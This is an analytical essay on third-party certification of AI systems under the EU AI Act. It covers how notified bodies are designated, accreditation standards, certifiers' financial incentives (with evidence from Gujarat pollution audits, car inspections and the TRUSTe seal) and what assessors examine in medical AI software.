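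In education, the clearest evidence of unchecked requirements comes from the EDDS Institute's audit of ten widely used school platforms in the United Kingdom. The institute conducted the audit between September and December 2025 and reported to Parliament's Education Committee in May 2026. Its auditors read the vendors' documents, inspected the systems, attended walkthroughs and examined how the companies were organised. They covered eight areas, including data protection, cybersecurity, safeguarding and the governance of AI features.

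The vendors could generally produce policies that promised compliance, and a school that read only those policies would have had no reason to worry. But the vendors often could not produce evidence that they had acted on them. In multiple cases, companies that handled children's data could not show a completed data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy), cybersecurity tests or working safeguarding controls. Their arrangements for overseeing AI features were often minimal or absent.

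The institute promotes its own verification framework, and its evidence supports more audits of the kind it carries out. It does not name the vendors or state how many of the ten had each failing, so outsiders cannot check the findings or hear the companies' side. It also counts restricted access as a risk, though a company that would not show its security tests may still have done them. One of its two sample scorecards rates a maths and spelling platform "strong" for privacy and for cybersecurity, yet lists incomplete data protection paperwork and little documented testing against break-ins. The audits are good reason to distrust policy documents, but they are weak evidence of how common each failing is in British schools. They also did not measure whether the platforms teach or mark well.

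Self-assessment can uncover neglected requirements too. When Autischer and colleagues assessed their emotion-recognition software, they began with a rebuilt copy of the original model, which chose correctly among four emotions about 54% of the time. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing, a weakness that the accuracy figure alone didn't reveal. They also found that the training images carried no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked whether the software was fair.

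The team used other software to label the faces, added images, built a larger model and repeated the assessment. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. (If both figures come from the same test, the new model is somewhat overconfident.) But accuracy was only 46% for people over 70. The team could not find more training images of older faces and reasoned that older people were not the art installation's main audience, so it left the fault in place and passed the software on fairness. For lack of time, it had also skipped other areas of the catalogue that it rated as equally risky.

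These choices are defensible for an art installation, and the team published them. A company assessing its own essay software under Annex VI would make similar choices while trying to meet a launch date, and would have no duty to publish them. An outsider reading the file might object to a passing result that ignored people over 70. But if the provider had never labelled the images by age, the file would contain no results for that group, and the outsider would have to request or run a new test.

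### The case for self-assessment

The provider knows its system better than any outside assessor does. It knows which data was hard to get and which parts of the code worry its engineers, and it can fix a fault on the day it finds one. Autischer and colleagues found that when they built the assessment into development, they produced much of the documentation as they worked. An outside assessor has to learn the system first, and someone has to pay for that time.

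A provider can also test every version before release, whereas outside tests tend to come late. The four-system test came three and a half years after Epic released its second sepsis model. Hospitals that trusted Epic's figure in the meantime were not badly misled about the AUC. Epic had also started on the improvements before the Michigan team published its criticism.

These are good reasons to expect a provider to find faults, but weaker reasons for a buyer to believe the provider's account of them, because the provider knows the most about the faults and also has the most to lose by disclosing them.

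Outside testing need not be expensive. In the study of 77,000 patients, Epic's model had already scored everyone during ordinary care, so the researchers only had to extract the data. They could do so because they worked at a hospital that used the model, which makes theirs a second-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. A certifier has no patients of its own, so it would need records from hospitals willing to share them to repeat the study.

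## How a certification body is set up and supervised

A company that certifies X-ray software needs hospital records to test the software on and an official appointment as a certifier. If the company is set up in Ireland, for example, its certificates have no standing under the AI Act until an Irish authority appoints it as a notified body, however good its tests are.

### From application to first certificate

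Articles 28 to 39 of the Act govern the appointment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows their wording since July. The company must have legal personality under the law of a member state, but a certifier from outside the EU can work through a subsidiary, as BSI (2026) does with a Dutch company in Amsterdam. The company also needs liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability.

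A certification body must be independent of the provider it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It may charge the provider for the assessment, but it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Neither its top managers nor its assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems.

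The word "using" could cause a problem. Read literally, it excludes a radiologist who works two days a week in a hospital that has such software, and who may be the person most likely to notice its faults. Hiring that radiologist as an outside expert might not help, because subcontractors have to meet the same requirements.

The company must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience in the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's requirements. It can subcontract some of the testing if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible and must have its own staff who can evaluate the subcontractors' work.

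The company then applies to a notifying authority, which appoints and monitors notified bodies. Ireland has named four such authorities, including its Health Products Regulatory Authority, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act. The application lists the types of AI the company wants to assess, using codes that the July amendment introduced. For the X-ray software, it would need AIP 0111 (medical devices) and AIH 0204 (machine learning that processes images and video). If it later wanted to assess a device built on generative AI, it would have to apply again for AIH 0301.

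The company attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise supplies documents that prove its competence. Once satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object to an accredited body and two months to object to one without accreditation. If nobody objects, the company can start work. The Commission publishes the company's name and gives it an identification number, which appears after the CE mark on products it has assessed. An initial certificate it issues for X-ray software can last up to five years.

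### Who checks the certifier afterwards

Notifying authorities must avoid conflicts of interest too. They may not carry out assessments or sell consultancy, and the officials who decide on an application must not be those who examined it. A state can leave the examination and monitoring to its accreditation body. Hungary has gone further and made its National Accreditation Authority the notifying authority.

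The authority can demand any relevant file from a notified body, including providers' documents. If the authority has good reason to think the body is failing, it must investigate, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and if the member state doesn't act, it can withdraw the designation itself. A government might well hesitate to close a certifier that its own manufacturers depend on.

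When a notified body loses its designation, the authority makes it withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the products pose no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take them over. The new body must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the first body losing its designation. If every other body is fully booked, a sound X-ray product could lose its certificate because of its certifier's failings.

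The AI Act requires regular monitoring of notified bodies but, unlike device law, sets no interval for a complete re-examination. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* describes a plan to re-examine device bodies five years after their appointment instead of three, and every five years after that. The Commission wanted to free up time because the EU urgently needed more notified bodies, and the change took effect in 2023. Five years may be reasonable for a body that assesses hip implants, but AI products could change completely between examinations.

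### The accreditation standards

Accreditors assess certifiers and laboratories against ISO and IEC standards, most of them in the 17000 series. The standard used determines which skills the accreditor checks.

| Standard | Who it is for | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluation against a defined scheme; a certification decision by someone who did not carry out the evaluation |
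| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competent audit teams; a first audit in two stages, yearly surveillance and recertification every three years |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Validated methods, suitable equipment and a sound estimate of the uncertainty in each measurement |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Everything in 17021-1, with added requirements on AI expertise and on how to audit AI |

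A laboratory with 17025 accreditation could run the X-ray software on 5,000 images and report a miss rate that others can rely on, but its accreditation would not cover the decision to certify the product. An auditor working under 17021-1 could check whether the provider investigates missed cases, but might never see the software run. Under 42006, the auditor must also understand AI, but still audits the provider's management system.

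European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, recommends 17065 for bodies that carry out Annex VII assessments. These assessments cover technical documentation as well as quality management, and the association regards examining that documentation as product certification. Jacobs and colleagues agree, pointing out that a body accredited only under 17021-1 has no proven competence to assess a technical system. For some procedures in other product laws, the association prefers 17021-1 but also requires auditors to know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it.

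The recommendation is not binding, but neither the EU nor the member states had chosen a standard for Annex VII when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, so national authorities have little other guidance. If a firm already certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, its accreditation probably won't be enough to make it a notified body.

### One application or two

The Irish company needs designations under two laws, because X-ray software goes through the device procedure. The European Parliament and Council added Article 28(8) to spare such companies a double examination. It lets a body file a single application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law, with the authorities cooperating to avoid repeating checks. Existing device bodies can use the same route. A body with designations under several product laws, such as those on devices and lifts, applies only once, and its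 AI Act designation then covers all of them.

The single application is available only where the product law also provides for it. BSI points out that the Medical Devices Regulation does not, since applicants must specify the activities defined in that regulation. Unless legislators change device law, the Irish company may have to apply twice. An established device body can at least reuse the documents and certificates from its earlier designation.

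BSI wants authorities to treat AI Act designation as an extension of the existing one and examine only what is new, such as the ability to test training data. As a large device certifier, BSI would benefit from this. The idea is still sensible for independence and integrity, where the two laws have similar requirements and an authority has already checked that the certifier meets them. Relying on the earlier check would be risky for staff competence, and BSI accepts that certifiers should have to prove their AI expertise separately.

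### The 18-month rule

Under the amended Article 43(3), bodies already appointed under device law may assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that the authorities checked their independence, integrity and staff when appointing them. The legislators allowed this so that device makers would not be left without an assessor. The bodies must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

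The duties for AI in devices begin on 2 August 2028, and it is unclear whether the power will still exist by then. In the amendment's preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe a power that lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in late January 2028, six months before the duties start. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. The preamble's numbered paragraphs, or recitals, are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The new Annex XIV, which is binding, adds to the uncertainty because it allows only bodies designated under the AI Act to carry out assessments and does not mention the exception in Article 43(3).

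The law is probably better read as letting a body that applies on time keep its power while the authority considers the application. Otherwise a body that applied in January 2028, as the law permits, would have to stop work within days and wait. The power would also have existed only while no device maker had to comply. Even on this reading, Article 43(3) does not specify what happens to a body that misses the deadline, or to one whose application is still pending in August.

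If the power lapses in January, only bodies with a full AI Act designation could assess a new X-ray product that summer. Products already on sale could stay on sale unchanged, so any shortage of designated bodies would affect new products and major redesigns. A hospital might have to keep using software with a known weakness because the provider could not get the improved version assessed. Providers would also have a reason to rush products out before August.

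A more basic problem with the staff condition, according to BSI, is that the authorities that appointed device bodies checked whether their staff could assess medical devices, not whether they understood AI. BSI was commenting on the Commission's proposal, but the final text keeps the condition and treats the existing appointment as proof that a body meets it. A lenient authority could therefore accept AI expertise that nobody has checked, while a strict one could conclude that no device body in its country qualifies.

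These questions would no longer arise for medical devices if legislators moved the device laws to Section B, because Article 43(3) would not apply to those devices. Taylor Wessing expects legislators to work out how the two sets of rules fit together mainly in the pending revision of device law.

### Whether there will be enough certifiers

The existing notified bodies, 51 for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests, are the obvious candidates for this work. Probably very few have been designated under the AI Act so far, because many countries had nobody to appoint them. Member states were supposed to name their notifying and market surveillance authorities by August 2025. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 had named both and six had named neither. The Netherlands, where BSI has its notified body, had only draft legislation.

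The July amendment lets the authority that appoints device bodies step in, but only for the single application. Device law does not yet provide for that application.

Team-NB (2025), the association of medical device notified bodies, told the Commission that frequent rule changes leave companies unevenly prepared, which makes assessments more expensive. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that an incomplete application can take several rounds of questions. The specialists handling it cannot work on another product in the meantime. Team-NB also asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs.

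After legislators agreed the new dates in 2026, Team-NB argued that the extra year was too short. It thought designation procedures might begin in early 2027 if legislators moved quickly. That would leave less than two years to appoint certifiers and have them assess every product that needs it. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and differences between countries, and predicts that implementation will fail for medical devices if policy does not change.

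Its members would gain from lighter designation and from compensation, so it has reasons to sound alarmed. But the delay in naming authorities is documented, and one specialist interviewed by Medical Device Network also blames slow designation rather than a lack of willing certifiers. The European Commission plans guidelines on the competences certifiers need and on how to designate them. If the guidelines are published before applications arrive, they could prevent 27 countries from setting different tests.

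### Specialist certifiers and AI tools

New firms could add capacity. Scarlet, for example, is a notified body that specialises in medical software. A specialist does not need experts on sterilisation or implant materials, so it can hire people who understand machine learning instead. But a new firm's independence is harder to judge if it takes money from outside investors. The Act's independence rule covers providers, their competitors and other operators, meaning companies that make, sell or use AI systems. It does not mention an investor who owns shares in both the certifier and a company it assesses, so such a case would come under the certifier's general duty to be impartial.

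AI could make assessment faster. Much of the work consists of comparing long documents, and software could check whether the miss rate in the X-ray company's brochure matches the one in its test report, or whether a risk listed in one file is missing from another. A certifier that relied on such a tool would need to know how often the tool overlooks discrepancies. The Act also requires a notified body to have competent personnel, and a tool can't replace them. The body must keep providers' information confidential too, and sending a provider's source code to an outside AI service could breach that duty.

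### The plan for American assurance laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include American hospital systems and technology companies, tried to create a network of testing laboratories that no law required anyone to use. Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues, several of them CHAI leaders, proposed the network in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The laboratories would test models on data from varied groups of patients and share the results. In 2024 CHAI published draft rules for certifying the laboratories. The rules were based on ISO/IEC 17025 and required disclosure of conflicts of interest.

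Academic medical centres were natural hosts because they had the patient records that an independent certifier lacks. But many of them also develop AI, sometimes with the technology companies in the coalition. A start-up might have had to hand its X-ray software to a hospital that was building a competing product, and disclosing this conflict would not have removed it. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that established companies and institutions would be judging their competitors.

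CHAI abandoned the network and later worked with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, on guidance and voluntary certification. Under the EU's rules, most of the network's proposed hosts could not have become notified bodies, because they develop or use high-risk AI themselves. The EU's certifiers are therefore more independent, but they have to get their data from elsewhere. One solution would be for hospitals to supply the records while a separate body designs and runs the test and decides whether to certify.

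### The British roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three options, which were certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assessment methods, and accrediting the firms that offer assessments. It favoured the first option but thought the field too young to introduce it immediately. A consortium is to start with a voluntary code of ethics, then work on the skills assessors need and the information companies should give them. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assessment methods.

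This order makes sense while there are few agreed tests for accrediting a firm. A professional qualification would also help a hospital that wants to hire one good assessor for a single project. It would be less effective against pressure from an employer, since a well-qualified assessor can still work for a firm that rushes its reports. For that reason, the independence rules for notified bodies apply to the whole organisation.

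### What an education certifier would need

A company that wanted to certify the essay software could not follow the Irish company's path, because the Act lets providers of educational AI assess their own systems. The codes in Annex XIV would let the company describe the technology, for example as AI that processes text, but the only uses they cover are regulated products and biometrics. The company could still offer voluntary certificates, and it could be accredited under 17065 if an accreditor was willing.

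To certify a system that scores applicants' essays, a certification body would need experts in educational measurement, whom a device certifier has no reason to employ. They would have to work out whether the scores are consistent, whether they mean the same for applicants from different schools, and whether they predict anything about later study. The certifier would also have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, because two experienced readers may disagree about the same essay.

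Assessing software for schools also requires expertise in child safety. An assessor of a tutoring product has to consider what happens if a pupil discloses abuse to it, who sees the message, and how quickly. Few engineers have dealt with such cases, but teachers and safeguarding officers have. If the certifier followed the Act's standard, however, those who already use high-risk AI at work could fail the same independence rule as the radiologist. Examination boards know a great deal about marking, but many develop or buy marking software.

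To accredit the company, the accreditor would need a scheme that defines the requirements, the test methods and the rules for granting and withdrawing certificates. A scheme for hospital software could draw on device law, established technical standards and authorities with years of experience. For essay scoring, someone would have to write most of the scheme from scratch, and if the company wrote it alone, it would be selling certification against its own requirements.

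Before the Commission can extend outside assessment to education, it has to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. They are unlikely to build it while no provider has to use it. BSI makes a related argument about the AI Act as a whole, that certifiers invest in expertise when they know when the duties begin. For education, the Commission could encourage this investment by announcing a start date for mandatory assessment several years ahead and commissioning the scheme in the meantime.

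## Who pays the certifier and why it matters

A certifier of essay software would need income, and certifiers usually get it by charging the companies they assess. In most certification markets, those companies also choose their certifier and can switch to another next time.

The AI Act keeps this arrangement. A provider that needs an assessment under Annex VII may choose any notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, and device law gives the X-ray company the same freedom. For systems meant for the police, immigration and asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public authority does the assessment instead. But public ownership alone does not change who pays. A state-run notified body in the Czech Republic charges device makers between €190 and €305 an hour, according to the Czech Metrology Institute's *Price list CMI Medical*.

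Notified bodies charge other fees on top of the hours they bill. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities (EUR)* (2026) lists €6,048 for an application and between €2,520 and €10,584 a year to maintain a device certificate. TÜV Rheinland's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* (2025) lists €2,480 for the application and a basic annual fee of €2,410. EU law requires notified bodies to publish such lists, but the prices are only a guide and bind neither side, as Chambers' *Commission publishes updated list of notified bodies standard fees* explains.

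A certifier that bills by the hour earns most of its money for an assessment even if it refuses the certificate. But refusing puts later income at risk, such as annual fees, the renewal and payment for assessing the client's next product.

### When it pays to pass a bad product

Suppose the certifier discovers that the X-ray software misses too many collapsed lungs. Call the business it keeps by passing the product anyway B, the chance that someone catches it q, and its loss if caught L. A certifier that cares only about money passes the product when

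B > q × L

Suppose keeping a client is worth €200,000 to a certifier over the coming years, and being caught passing a product that should fail would cost it €5 million in compensation, lost clients and perhaps its designation. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected loss is €100,000, so the certifier is better off financially if it passes the product. If the chance rises to 10%, the expected loss is €500,000, and the certifier is better off failing it. The break-even chance of detection is 4%.

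The other way to change the result is to reduce B, the certifier's gain from pleasing the company. If an authority assigns certifiers and the X-ray company has no say in who assesses it next, that gain is almost nothing. Even a 2% chance of a large loss is then enough to deter the certifier.

Few assessors are likely to do this calculation. More often, an assessor has to decide whether to ask for another test when the file is ambiguous and the client has been pleasant to work with for six years. The same three quantities still affect how a firm trains its assessors and whom it promotes.

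L is also limited, because a firm can't lose more than it has. For a small specialist with €1 million in assets and insurance, refusing a €200,000 client makes financial sense only if the chance of detection is at least 20%.

The essay software is the harder case because its errors are so hard to spot that q, the chance of detection, is very low. If q were 0.5%, the certifier's expected loss would be only €25,000, and even a fairly small client would be worth more than that.

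### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and the regulator's approval, which a firm could lose for filing false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

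Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, 233, for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

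- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

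Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, most of them just inside it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

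About six months after the last audits, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. (Standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The researchers think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

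The results should be credited to the package as a whole, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts need one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. The old fee would not have paid for the measurements, even with assigned auditors.

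The evidence for the accuracy bonus alone is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the start of that year could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants that still hired their own auditors. The experiment cannot show what random assignment would achieve by itself, though people often cite it as if it had tested that.

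The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors. Whether the result applies to AI depends mostly on the back-checks, which worked because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. X-ray software is at least as easy to re-test as a factory, since a second laboratory can run the identical version on the identical images. For the essay software, a second team could repeat the calculations, but no one can pay an auditor for accuracy without first deciding what counts as a fair score.

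### Competition for lenient certifiers

In vehicle emissions testing, the customer wants only to pass. New York State licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and they could also take their repair business elsewhere.

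Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93%. This is a small effect, equivalent to passing about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. It probably arose because stations feared losing customers. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby, while competition increased leniency most at new stations, which had customers to win.

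A larger effect appears in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when the government let in another company. At the existing stations, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution rose by about 20%.

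The change was greatest where a lone station got its first competitor. Additional competitors made little difference, and Barahona and colleagues think this explains the New York result, because most stations there already had rivals. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection companies, they also found almost no effect.

This evidence complicates the case for more notified bodies. More of them would shorten the queues for device assessments but would also give the X-ray company more certifiers to choose from. The AI Act limits one kind of shopping around by requiring a notified body to tell the others when it refuses a certificate. It doesn't stop a company from asking colleagues which certifier is easiest and applying there first.

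A certifier also has more to lose than a garage, and its assessors write long reports that an authority can read. Chile's figures give reason to worry about an effect in the same direction, but they are a poor guide to its size.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. The organisation began as a non-profit in 1997 and became a for-profit company in 2008. Its seal resembled a voluntary certificate for school software because no law required it and visitors could not check the privacy practices behind it.

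Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites that carried the TRUSTe seal with about half a million popular sites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested websites for junk mail, harmful downloads and similar problems. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the sites without the seal. The gap remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

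Part of the explanation is adverse selection, because a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a famous one. Careful checks would have countered this, but TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Edelman found a report of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any of them required a member to change anything. Assuming that sites did not change their behaviour over time, the share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from none of 28 in early 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006.

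Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and the ratings measured things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts can be true, because a certifier may improve every client a little and still attract clients that are worse than average.

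A rival, BBBOnLine, did better. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 287 sites BBBOnLine had certified as untrustworthy, though 3 is too few for a firm comparison. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, built up a backlog and eventually stopped taking new applicants.

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly rechecks between 2006 and January 2013, and had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and a ban on misrepresenting its procedures, which the FTC (2015) made final the following March. The payment was less than $200 for each missed recheck, while some clients paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, so L in the model was tiny. TRUSTe later paid New York State another $100,000 over inadequate checks of websites used by children, according to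 IAPP's *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated*.

In 2021 the FTC removed a company called Aristotle from its list of approved certifiers of children's online services, the first removal in two decades. A senior official blamed the "clear conflict of interest" created when companies pay the certifier that supervises them. According to MLex's *Aristotle International says it respected COPPA privacy rules* (2021), Aristotle said it had followed the rules and left for business reasons, with only two clients remaining.

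### What restrains a certifier

Certifiers can fairly reply that garages and website seals are a low standard of comparison. A notified body with a century-old reputation would be foolish to risk it for one client. Reputation had some value even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge more. But a certifier has two reputations, one with the public for rigour and one with clients for being easy to deal with. In Chile, pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened, which Barahona and colleagues interpret as stations building a reputation for easy passes. A reputation for rigour should be a stronger incentive for certifiers in hospitals, where doctors notice bad software, than in admissions offices.

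Accreditation mainly establishes that a certifier is competent. It helps only if the accreditor also looks for leniency and is willing to act on it. Gujarat's auditors had official approval. New York inspected every station at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

Liability raises L directly. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligence, since TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its seal at all. But victims may wait a long time for compensation, as women with faulty PIP breast implants did after suing the certifier.

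Repeat inspection is the most promising of these restraints, provided that someone other than the original certifier does it. A certifier that rechecks the X-ray company each year may catch new faults, but to report an old one it must admit that it missed or ignored the fault the first time. Gujarat's back-checkers did not have this conflict because they had not done the original inspections.

The state could instead do the work or pay for it. Figures that Barahona and colleagues cite from California offer some support for this, since state officials there failed more than twice the share of cars that private stations did. Yet Gujarat introduced private auditors because its courts thought that government inspections had failed. A ministry that wants its country's software industry to grow can pressure an assessor as effectively as a client can. An underfunded agency also develops backlogs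 or hands work back to industry, as the US aviation regulator does when it lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of their own aircraft.

### What the remedies would cost a small company

Suppose the essay company has 12 employees and sales of €1 million a year, and that assessing its product takes 100 hours. At €255 an hour, a typical rate on the Czech list, the work costs €25,500. Adding an application fee and the first annual fee, at TÜV Rheinland's or BSI's lowest rates, brings the total to between €30,000 and €34,000, or about 3% of sales. The prices are for medical devices and the hours are a guess, but the estimate gives a basis for comparing the remedies.

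| Remedy | Effect on the incentive | Cost to the essay company |
|---|---|---|
| An authority assigns the certifier | B falls towards zero | About the same fee, but no choice of a quicker or cheaper firm |
| Companies pay into a pool according to size | Ends direct payment; B falls only if assignment goes with it | Probably well under €30,000, with larger companies paying more |
| A second body back-checks 20% of assessments | q rises | About €5,100 on average if it repeats all the work |
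| One certifier per market, chosen by tender | B falls towards zero | The tender price, with nowhere else to go if the certifier is slow |
| Stricter liability | L rises | Higher fees to cover the certifier's insurance |
| The state pays | Ends direct payment; B falls only if the company cannot choose | No fee, but possibly a long wait |

The wait could cost more than any of the fees. Universities choose admissions software before the application season, so a company whose certificate arrives a month late might lose a year of new contracts. For a firm this size, a free assessment with a nine-month queue is worse than a €30,000 bill.

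Back-checks are good value. With B at €200,000 and L at €5 million, the certifier needs to face a 4% chance of detection. If a second body re-examines 20% of assessments, it reaches that figure by recognising only one in five of the wrongly passed products it re-examines. Repeating only the tests, not the paperwork review, would be cheaper still. The cost should come from a pool, because otherwise a small company picked at random could receive a second bill for €25,500.

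Sliding fees already exist on a small scale. The Swedish notified body RISE charges between 30,000 and 90,000 kronor a year for a device certificate, depending on the client's staff, turnover and balance sheet (*List of Standard Fees*, 2025). A pool could set the fee for the whole assessment in the same way.

Assignment needs some adjustment for software. An assessor may need weeks to understand an essay-scoring model, and a new assessor every year would charge for those weeks again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. Three to five years seems reasonable, with the authority choosing at random among certifiers that know the field. If only one certifier does, as could easily happen in education, assignment changes nothing and the authority has to rely mostly on back-checks. Barahona and colleagues propose a less strict form of assignment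 for cars, in which drivers could pay a tax to leave their assigned station.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost an extra $1,300 or so per plant, including some of what plants spent on cleaning up, and brought benefits of about $7,300. India has since adopted part of the idea nationally, with rules of August 2025 that provide for random assignment of environmental auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But industries may also hire their own auditors to check compliance, according to Mongabay's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

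As long as the AI Act lets the essay company assess itself, no authority can impose these measures on it. The owner of a voluntary scheme could still assign the certifiers, pool the fees and pay for back-checks, but a company that disliked the arrangement could buy a certificate from a less demanding scheme. Universities could prevent that by naming the schemes they accept when they invite bids.

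## What is tested in a health AI system

An assessor of X-ray software will probably spend most of the assessment reading the provider's technical file, which describes the product, the data used to develop it and the provider's own tests. The assessor looks for gaps in the file, asks the provider questions and sometimes runs additional tests.

Two documents set out what European assessors look for. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a list of more than 180 questions from the European and German associations of notified bodies. The list covers device law and leaves the AI Act's specific requirements to a later revision, but Team-NB (2026) still listed it as current at the end of June. The second document is the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states. Usually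 cited as MDCG 2025-6, it gives non-binding guidance on how the device regulations and the AI Act apply together.

Neither document sets a pass mark. The notified bodies ask about the provider's processes, so an assessor asks, for example, how the company decided what share of collapsed lungs its software must detect, and then judges the reasoning.

The assessor may issue a certificate without reading the file for a particular device. Device law requires the assessor to examine at least one representative device in each category for class IIa, and at least one in each generic group for class IIb. MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to AI devices.

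### Purpose and risks

If the assessor picks the X-ray file, they start with the intended purpose, where the provider states what the software is for, which patients it suits and who should use it. The X-ray company might write that its software uses frontal chest images of adults to reorder hospital radiologists' worklists. Team-NB and IG-NB also want the description to cover working conditions, including stress, shift work and frequently changing colleagues.

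The assessor produces no evidence of its own at this step, but the company's wording of whom the software is for determines what it must prove in the rest of the file. If the company leaves out children, it doesn't need to test the software on them. The instructions should then warn hospitals not to use it on children, but a busy hospital with a children's ward could easily miss that warning.

In the risk analysis, the provider lists what could go wrong and what it has done about each danger. The notified bodies ask about images in the wrong format, patients outside the intended population and software downtime. They also expect a comparison with methods that do not use AI. Under the AI Act, the provider must consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as risks to health.

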